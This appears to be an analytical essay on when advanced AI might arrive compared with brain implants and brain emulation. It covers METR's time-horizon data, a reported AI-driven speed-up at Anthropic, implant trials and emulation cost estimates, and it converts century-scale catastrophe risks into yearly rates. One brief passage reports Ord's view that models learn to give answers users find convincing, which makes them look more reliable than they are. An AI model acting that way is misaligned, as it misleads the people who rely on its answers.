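METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. By May METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude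 Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The January update gave doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024, or about seven-fold and 17-fold growth a year respectively. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the update, puts growth at about ten-fold a year.

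Extending these trend lines shows why people who trust them expect AI soon. A year of one person's work is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16 hours. Starting from early 2026, the horizon would reach that length in late 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, or in spring 2030 at the older rate of every seven months. A model with a one-year horizon would still fail half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks cover only part of what people do at work. But even at the slower rate, the horizon would reach a year of work well before most of the median dates in the table.

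The same forum post predicted that the rate would fall back in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and that they could not keep increasing it as quickly once this training took up a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's horizons cannot confirm or refute this prediction because the best models have reached the limit of the test.

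The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that models can still be compared after older tests become too easy. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. An undated Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year, so progress in released models remains fast but shows little sign of having accelerated further over the past year.

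METR reported a different picture inside one company on 5 November 2026. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining AI development at Anthropic, with access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main conclusion: Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

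METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI helping with the research, though it considered that number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI is adding progress equal to about 80% of Anthropic's earlier pace.

The public figures show no acceleration partly because of which models they include. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that on public models alone, one could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7-fold, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9-fold. The strongest evidence that progress is speeding up depends partly on systems that outsiders cannot test.

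Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but readers have to take more on trust than METR would like.

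The finding matters so much because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This is the feedback behind Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI able to do all white-collar work is eight years away at the old pace of progress. At a steady double pace, it is four years away. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, it is about six years away, and at the upper figure of 3 times, under three. But if the pace is double now and doubles again each year, the wait is a little under two years. Whether the present speed-up stays constant or keeps growing therefore matters more than its exact size.

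Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists people at present and that fully autonomous contributions are a small part of the work. METR saw signs that this would change soon. It saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its view of possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

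Several people revised their forecasts because of the report. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends speeding up this much at only about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions are in the right direction, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027.

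### Why others expect it to take longer

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks might then manage two months of full-time work when a computer can check every step, but only five to eight hours of typical work at an AI company.

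Current training methods reward success, so they work best where success is easy to recognise. METR acknowledges that the index behind its 1.9-fold figure also covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Alexander raises the possibility that progress will slow near the top of the human range, because fewer people have left examples of work at that level for a model to learn from.

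How much delay this justifies depends on whether the gap is growing. If horizons on ordinary work are three times shorter but grow at the same rate, ordinary work is about 1.6 doublings behind, which is five months at the faster of METR's rates and 11 months at the slower. Redwood found that the shortfall on ordinary company tasks did not seem to be growing rapidly. To argue for the late 2030s, a forecaster therefore has to identify a skill that hardly improves or explain why the gap should widen, beyond showing that models do worse on messy work.

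Ord told Wiblin that current models are useful but less reliable than they appear. He expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, plus mistakes that only a specialist would notice. He thinks models learn to produce answers that users find convincing, so people overestimate them. If so, models may also contribute less to AI research than their users believe.

Informal polls of Anthropic's staff provide some support for this. Those using its most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The company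 as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast, but the staff could still be right about their own work, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Ord finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could set off an intelligence explosion, but thinks it probably will not. Much depends on whether AI progress comes from many small adjustments or from rare new ideas. Current systems may be able to make the adjustments, but he does not think they have shown that they can produce an idea such as connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units.

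Ord makes the same distinction in mathematics. He was impressed when an AI system recently disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, but the system had been given the question. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could have stated a question about how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord doubts that current AI can create a new theory of that kind, or pick out the interesting questions from an endless supply of dull ones.

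If he is right, the present speed-up could be temporary. The system that is eight years away at the old pace would arrive only one year earlier if progress ran at double speed for a year and then returned to normal.

Even a very intelligent machine might lack experience. Ord compares one trained entirely in a data centre to a brilliant graduate applying for a first job. It might be the best entry-level journalist anyone had hired, but it would never have dealt with the reaction to a controversial story. He thinks reaching senior competence could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learned, but they could not learn from events that had not yet happened. If he is right, inexperience would delay the effects of AI more than its arrival. The argument matters most under strict definitions, such as the expert panel's, which require the machine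 to outperform experienced professionals.

Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, also stressed practical skills. In January 2026 he said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI performance was. He expected "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay any complete change in society. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays his remarks from the Guardian, also reports that Gary Marcus, a retired neuroscience professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, though his remark gives no alternative date. Murray's point about uneven performance still holds, but his claim that timelines were lengthening was out of date within months.

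Alexander adds that current methods may be unable to supply proper long-term memory or learning on the job, and that the notes a model writes for itself may be a poor substitute. A worldwide shortage of computing power from about 2028 could also slow progress more than he expects.

The early and late forecasts partly overlap. Ord, whose median is 2038, said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. Alexander, whose median is 2034, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. METR's report measured progress on well-defined tasks, so it did not resolve the arguments about new ideas or job experience. It did weaken the argument that AI would add little to AI research in the near future. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz on the subject, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Ord spoke four months before the report appeared, so his 2038 median does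 not reflect it.

### How the dates have moved

The month a forecast was made matters as well as the year, because expectations can shift within a year. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how expected timelines shortened after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024. They lengthened during 2025 and shortened again in early 2026, although AI improved fairly steadily throughout.

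The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed in much the same way. *AI 2027* put fully autonomous coding in 2027. By the start of 2026 the group expected it in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. In April its forecasters brought their dates forward, and Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August they shortened their timelines slightly. Their August update defines an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding. The November forecast concerns a superhuman researcher, a harder standard, so comparing the years alone understates the latest change.

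Between 26 July and 26 October, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI also moved earlier by almost a year, from August 2028 to September 2027, and the median for the first general AI by nearly two years, from October 2032 to November 2030. Both changes happened before METR published its report. By October, the date at the early end of the range for weakly general AI had already passed, so some forecasters had either not updated their answers or thought that an existing system might qualify.

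The large surveys are slower to reflect events, but their forecasts also change. The 2047 median for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than the median from a 2022 survey of 738 researchers. The respondents behind the 2047 date answered when GPT-4 was the only system discussed above that existed, so their date is a poor guide to what AI researchers think now, even apart from the effect of the survey's wording.

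These forecasts partly depend on one another. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's. Lifland has since moved his date by about three years, largely because of one report about one company. Several forecasts that agree may therefore rest on the same few pieces of evidence, and counting them separately would make an early date look better supported than it is.

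### How much to leave for late or never

The chance that civilisation is lost first depends more on the late end of each forecast than on the median, but few forecasters say much about late arrival. The AI Futures Project's headline figures stop at the end of 2027. Ord gives a median and says only broadly that AI could come in the late 2030s or beyond. Metaculus shows the middle half of its forecast, which puts about a quarter of the probability for the first general AI after October 2036 but doesn't show how far after. On a different Metaculus question, Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), forecasters gave 96% in November 2025, leaving 4% for a later date or never, although parity may be an easier standard to meet.

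Alexander puts a quarter of his probability after 2045. He gives no specific mechanism for dates that late, but allows for them because he could be wrong about everything and because some well-informed people expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology. These are reasonable grounds for giving late dates some probability, but they don't establish whether it should be 10% or 30%.

The expert panel's 20% for no AGI before 2100 matches the invented "late fifth" in the earlier example. Combined with the 40% for its arrival between 2050 and 2100, this implies that civilisation would be exposed to background risk for an average of at least 24 years before AI arrived or the century ended.

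Evidence about the current pace of research brings the median forecast forward much more than it reduces the chance of a very late arrival. If present methods are enough to reach advanced AI, doubling the pace could save several years, but if they are not, faster work on them may only show sooner that they fail. Suppose METR's report persuades someone to give a 90% chance to arrival in two years and 10% to no arrival before 2100. The average time before 2100 in which civilisation could be lost without advanced AI having arrived is then about nine years, and four-fifths of it comes from the 10%.

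## How close are brain-computer merger and brain emulation?

If advanced AI arrived late, merger would have more time to arrive first. By late November 2026 a few dozen paralysed people were using brain implants to operate computers, but no implant had raised anyone's mental ability beyond the normal human range. Nobody had built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain, even a worm's. Brain-computer interfaces and emulation have little in common technically. An interface has to work for years inside a living person, whereas the scanning methods closest to producing an emulation work only on dead tissue.

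### What people can do with a brain implant

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. An electrode close to a neuron can pick up those pulses, and software learns which patterns go with which intended movements. Electrodes can also make nearby neurons fire by delivering a small current, which is how a cochlear implant gives a deaf person a sense of sound.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, places its electrodes directly in the brain. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull and a robot sews very fine threads into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or about 84 million for each electrode.

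Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. He is paralysed from the neck down and had been tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth. Some threads later pulled back from his brain. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, only 10–15% of his electrodes were working when Musk discussed the first two patients, yet he could still control a cursor. Neuralink then changed its methods and reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 people. It also says it has recorded no serious adverse event caused by the device (company claims collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, 2026). Twenty-one people are too few to rule out uncommon harms, and an electrode that stops working may make the implant less useful without injuring anyone.

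Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a progressive disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Regulators rely on pivotal trials when they decide whether to approve a device. The implant remains experimental, and the company did not say how many people the trial would include or when it might finish (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Musk had promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery during 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Elon Musk*), but Neuralink added about ten participants in ten months, well short of high volume.

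Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. In 2017, three people with earlier, wired implants managed between 1.4 and 3.7. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several Neuralink participants have reached the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse, and that one passed 10 in his first week. If the tests are comparable, the best result has risen less than threefold in about nine years. Further gains may be harder because participants steer the cursor by intending to move a hand, and they may not be able to intend movements much faster than other people make them.

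Typing has improved too. Two people in a trial by BrainGate, an academic research programme, typed by attempting finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, after as few as 30 practice sentences. That was 110 characters a minute, against 90 for an earlier BrainGate implant that decoded imagined handwriting, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink claims up to 40 words a minute. Decoding attempted speech is faster still. Groups at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, and Neuralink's speech trial aims for 140, about the pace of conversation.

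Other companies make different compromises. Synchron puts its electrodes inside a blood vessel next to the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull but gives a coarser signal. Merge Labs, a start-up co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, hopes to replace electrodes with molecules and ultrasound. Paradromics wants more capacity, and its *Clinical Study* gives a rate of more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. This is the company's own benchmark of how much information its device can carry, not a speed at which a patient has communicated.

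All these systems restore abilities that most people already have, so none of them meets the standard for merger.

### Would a faster link make a person more intelligent?

People who expect merger through an interface usually argue from bandwidth. A computer can find an answer in a fraction of a second, but a person needs several seconds to type the question and longer to read the reply. If an implant removed those delays, the computer might come to feel like part of the person's memory. The two halves of the brain already exchange signals through roughly 200 million nerve fibres and normally behave as one mind, so a connection with enough bandwidth might join a brain to a computer in the same way.

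The objection is that the brain itself limits how fast people can take in information. Most people read about 250 words a minute. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next, so they take in about 25 bits per second. If Vinge's figure of a million bits per second for the optic nerve is right, the eye could deliver text thousands of times faster than anyone can understand it, and adding a second fast channel would not obviously help.

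The Neuralink participant who passed 10 bits per second can now control a cursor slightly faster than most people can with a mouse, but there is no reason to think this has made him better at mathematics. Some of the speed of these systems also comes from software rather than the brain. In the BrainGate trial, a language model turned the decoded letters into accurate sentences, so a better language model could produce faster text from the same neural signals.

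A supporter of merger could reply that reading is slow because text has to pass through the eyes, language and conscious attention, and that an implant might bypass all three. That is possible in principle, but engineers would have to write information into the parts of the brain that handle ideas and memories. To do so, they would need to know how those parts represent an idea, which probably differs from person to person. Current implants avoid this problem by reading the motor cortex, where signals relate to movements in a comparatively simple way.

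Adding electrodes also damages the brain, because every thread displaces tissue, as Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes. Neuralink's patent describes growing neurons outside the body and laying them on the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record their activity, and light would stimulate them. This might allow many more connections with less damage, but a patent does not show that the method works in people. The idea is also not new, since two of the named inventors left in 2021 to found another company.

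The value of even a perfect brain-computer link depends on what the computer can do. If it only stores facts and runs searches, the link is just a more convenient way to do what people already do with a phone. If it does most of the hard thinking, it would probably count as advanced AI even without the brain attached. The case for an interface coming first therefore depends on a person linked to a weaker computer becoming much more capable than the same person using that computer through a screen. No trial has shown such an effect.

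### How to copy a brain

Emulation copies the brain, which avoids the problem of connecting to a living one. The main plan dates from a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which led to a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, the plan is to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a working model, and run the model on a computer.

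*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) is the most thorough recent survey. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It also distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent a memory. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that hold memories, and could report that it had no memory of the event.

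To map a brain's individual connections, researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue to around 20 times its normal width so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections.

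Researchers have now mapped complete connectomes of fruit flies. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. A human sample of the same size contained about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

The table compares the three brains. The first cost row uses the roughly $100 per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues give for recent work on young zebrafish. The lower estimates for the mouse come from Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, and those for the human come from a 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The post relies on a language model for many of its calculations and gives most costs only to the nearest power of ten.

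| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Share mapped so far | All | About 0.2% | Less than a millionth |
| Raw images | About 100 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |
| Cost of a map at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Lower estimate with newer methods | – | $100 million | $4 billion, for imaging |
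| Hardware to run a very simple model | A gaming computer | 20 AI chips | 20,000 AI chips |

The newer methods explain the large gap between the two cost rows. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and that checking the tracing by hand would cost $7–21 billion, many times the cost of the images. Schons now thinks the work could take about five years. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels that make neurons easier to tell apart, and Google software that checks the tracing automatically. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

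Checking a whole human brain by hand is not feasible. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

Computers can already run very large brain models. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, at 1/120th of natural speed, for about five minutes of brain time. They had no human wiring diagram, so they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the model gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for 100 trillion connections, about twice as many as the Fudan model had. Such work shows that computers can handle the amount of calculation, but a model with guessed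 wiring does not reproduce any person's brain.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had their wiring diagram for about 40 years, but no one has yet emulated the animal faithfully. Critics often cite this as evidence that emulation is hopeless, while Schons replies that the worm is unusually awkward to study because it bends and swings its head so quickly that microscopes lose track of the cells. The best recordings cover about half its neurons for a few minutes, while researchers hold it still.

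Recordings matter because a connectome shows which neurons connect but little of what happens when one fires. Electron microscope images mostly don't show which chemical a connection uses, which receptors receive it or how strong its effect is. They also miss hormones and other chemicals that change the behaviour of whole brain regions. Zanichelli and colleagues could not say which of these details an emulation needs and consider this a central unsolved problem.

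Even so, researchers have learned more from wiring alone than many would have expected. In 2024 a group at Berkeley built a model of all 140,000 neurons in the fly brain. When they fed it artificial sugar signals, the activity spread through the wiring to the neurons that control feeding, much as in a real fly. But the group had silenced most of the model to prevent interference, and it could not fly, court or learn. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports that another team cut a connectome-based model down to a minimal circuit for walking, but warns that success in a model does not show what a living animal needs.

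Learning is probably the hardest part to emulate. Most brain models hold the strength of every connection fixed. According to the forum post, a human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory. To fix this, researchers would have to know how connections change over hours and days. They can't watch this happen, because the microscopes that show connections in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so they capture each connection only once.

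Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and some sedatives stop them forming memories, although neither changes the brain's basic wiring at first. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. According to the post, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be coherent but drift away from the original person, somewhat like someone on a long course of a powerful drug. Whether that would still count as merger depends on how closely, and for how long, the emulation must "behave as that brain would".

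Recording brain activity is harder in larger animals. Current optical methods can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements per second. Schons puts the rate for a complete human recording at 17.2 trillion measurements per second, over 800,000 times more. Zanichelli and colleagues think this will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They propose instead to learn how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and then apply those rules to maps of larger brains. This will work only if the same rules hold in human brains.

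### When might an emulation arrive?

The most widely quoted date for brain emulation is 2064. It comes from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which estimates a 50% chance of emulation by that year if emulation ever arrives. Sarma and colleagues leave out that condition and credit the estimate to the 2008 roadmap.

Sandberg's model generated 100,000 possible futures. For each, it randomly drew the level of detail an emulation needs, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a path for the price of computing. It also drew a year within the following three decades for serious work on scanning to begin, then a time for that work to succeed and another for neuroscientists to learn how to interpret the scans. Emulation arrived once computing, scanning and interpretation were all in place.

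Among the model's futures in which emulation arrived, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4%. In a fifth of all the futures, computers never became powerful enough. Counting those futures would lower the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. Sandberg advised against treating that fifth as a serious estimate of the chance of failure, and said that the whole model largely combines his own guesses.

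The result depends heavily on the assumed price of computing. An earlier version used different price data and gave a median of 2059. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in Overcoming Bias' *Computing cost floor soon*, that this version had the price reach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg then tried a simple exponential with no floor, which moved the median to 2115 because it followed the slow long-run trend in prices instead of the faster progress since 2000.

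Spending on AI has since made much more computing available. The forum post estimates that a fairly detailed human emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At around $30,000 each, 20,000 of them cost $600 million, which is within Sandberg's largest budget, and AI companies already own far more chips than that. In his model, computing was the last requirement to arrive 56% of the time. If the post's level of detail is sufficient, enough computing already exists, and the date depends on scanning and interpretation, the parts for which Sandberg had the least evidence.

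More recent opinions are vaguer. Schons expects emulations of flies or fish larvae within years and a human one probably within the next few decades. In January 2026, *NeuroAI and Beyond* listed a computer model based on a complete mouse connectome among its five-year goals, but noted that five-year goals in this field may be too ambitious. In April 2026, another paper with the same main title placed a primate model ten years away and a functional "digital twin" of the human brain twenty years away. These goals were set by people who want to do the research. Also, a digital twin of a typical human brain would not be a copy of a particular person's brain.

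On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a 0.5% chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI and a 4.5% chance that it will have happened within five years after AGI. Only 92 people had answered the first question and 85 the second, far fewer than had forecast the arrival of general AI. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because there were so few forecasters and they had little to gain from choosing carefully between 0.5% and 2%. The fact that both numbers are low is more informative, because it agrees with the forum post and with most of the opinions that AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* describes.

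### Why both routes depend on AI

Research aimed at emulation might produce brain-like AI first. Someone who learned how the cortex stores memories or makes plans could use the principle in an ordinary program long before anyone had copied a whole brain. AISafety.info compares this to flight in 1900, when an engineer who understood how birds stay up could have built a fixed-wing aircraft more easily than a mechanical bird.

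This argument may matter little today. The forum post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would make AI arrive about a day sooner, since current AI draws little on neuroscience and $100 million is a small part of neuroscience funding. The argument would be stronger if current AI methods stalled and researchers needed new ideas.

Hanson is the best-known dissenter. As of 2024 he expected emulations to come before other forms of cheap AGI, largely because he thought AGI might be more than a century away. Sarma and colleagues argue that emulation faces different obstacles from machine learning, so a stall in AI would not necessarily stall emulation too.

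AI also speeds up emulation. Programs already trace neurons through the images, and recent ones make far fewer mistakes. The forum post estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months, and more probably over a year, even if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. The AI would still have to wait for chemicals to soak into tissue and for cultured neurons to mature. It would also make sense to test the process on mice first, since scanning destroys the brain and a mistake would be permanent.

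This estimate doesn't necessarily contradict the 4.5% in five years, because the two assume different things. The post assumes superintelligence and about $10 billion of equipment. The Metaculus question is about AGI, and forecasters there separately expect superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Governments and companies might also not want to spend the money.

Brain-computer interfaces are having trouble keeping up with AI. Wood's *Future Technology* retells an argument by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who compared merging with rapidly improving AI to thumbing a lift from an express train. Merger requires AI to improve slowly enough for people to stay in charge. Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first patient to permission for a pivotal trial. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for the best AI models rose from minutes to many hours.

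### How much merger adds

The earlier example gave merger a constant hazard of 0.5% a year. Sandberg's model instead gives emulation almost no chance of arriving before 2040, then about 2.6% a year in the 2050s, and in a fifth of its futures emulation never arrives. Suppose AI arrives independently of emulation, at a constant hazard with a median wait of 12 years. Emulation then comes first about 11% of the time, which is more than 20 times the Metaculus figure.

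The true chance is probably much closer to the Metaculus figure. Cheap computing and good software for tracing neurons would make early emulation more likely, but they would also tend to come with early AI. Sandberg's dates also assume that serious work on human-scale scanning starts at a random time before the mid-2040s. Fewer than 500 people work in the field, so there is little sign of an early start.

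The chance that merger comes first is also larger than the amount by which merger raises the chance that either technology arrives before civilisation is lost. If an emulation appears in 2045 and advanced AI would have appeared in 2050, the emulation matters to survival only if a disaster would have struck in those five years. Merger helps most when advanced AI would not have come this century.

The earlier example, which left out merger and assumed a one-fifth chance of no AI before 2100, gave a 76.4% chance that AI comes first and a 5.4% chance that the loss of civilisation does. Suppose that in a third of the cases without AI before 2100, somebody would complete an emulation around 2075. The chance that AI or merger arrives by 2100, before any loss of civilisation, then rises to about 82%. If the share is a tenth instead of a third, the chance is about 78%.

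The lower figure, a tenth, seems more plausible. An emulation is easier to improve than a brain, so one finished in 2075 would probably lead to advanced AI before 2100. Few futures would therefore have emulation by 2075 but no advanced AI by 2100. Both figures make little difference to the chance that civilisation is lost first, which falls from 5.4% to 5.1% with a third and to 5.3% with a tenth, because two-thirds of the dangerous years would already have passed by 2075.

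## How likely is civilisation to be lost in any year from causes other than AI?

The worked examples so far used a background risk of 0.2% a year, mainly because it made the arithmetic easy. Most published estimates instead give the chance of a disaster over a century or by a fixed date, and many concern disasters from which civilisation might well recover. To get a yearly chance of losing civilisation, a forecaster has to convert these figures to yearly ones and estimate the chance that civilisation would not recover, which is much harder.

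### From a century's risk to a yearly one

If the hazard stays level, the chance of surviving a century is exp(−100h), where h is the yearly hazard. A century's risk of R therefore corresponds to

h = −ln(1 − R) / 100.

For a risk of 10% per century, −ln(0.9) is 0.1054, so the hazard is about 0.105% a year. Dividing 10% by 100 gives 0.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails when the risk is large, since it gives 0.5% a year for a 50% risk per century, when the correct figure is 0.69%.

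A yearly chance can also be converted into a chance over a longer period. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, warns that even a one-in-1,000 yearly chance adds up over the long term. It comes to 9.5% over a century and 7.1% between 2026 and 2100, but only 1.2% over 12 years, the median wait for AI used in the earlier examples.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of "existential catastrophe", which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, over the next hundred years. The list below leaves out AI.

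| Cause | Chance in a century |
|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |

These add up to about 9%, or roughly 0.09% a year, less than half the figure in the earlier examples. Well over half of the total comes from the two catch-all rows, for unforeseen and other human-made risks, and only about a hundredth comes from nuclear war.

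Ord's definition is also broader than the loss of civilisation. A permanent worldwide tyranny could destroy humanity's potential while continuing scientific research, and might even build advanced AI. If one accepts his judgement of each cause, his 0.09% is therefore more likely to overestimate the background risk than to underestimate it. Ord did not claim much precision, writing in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that the numbers are meant "to show the right order of magnitude".

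In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said he thought the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*. The most alarming predictions had assumed the highest of four standard paths for greenhouse gases, but the world was heading for somewhere between the lowest two. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It had been 1.5°C to 4.5°C for 40 years and was now 2.5°C to 4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the possibility of a value above that range.

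He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. A foundation that had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. Larger arsenals matter a good deal to his estimate, which he had kept low partly because nobody knew of a way for the existing weapons to cause extinction.

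For pandemics, the changes were mixed. Researchers produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two, but other scientists were still making pathogens more dangerous to study them. Ord gave no new estimates, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and thought none of the risks had changed that much.

### The 2022 tournament

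The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a wider range of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone and later joined teams to exchange arguments and write up their reasons. They could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion.

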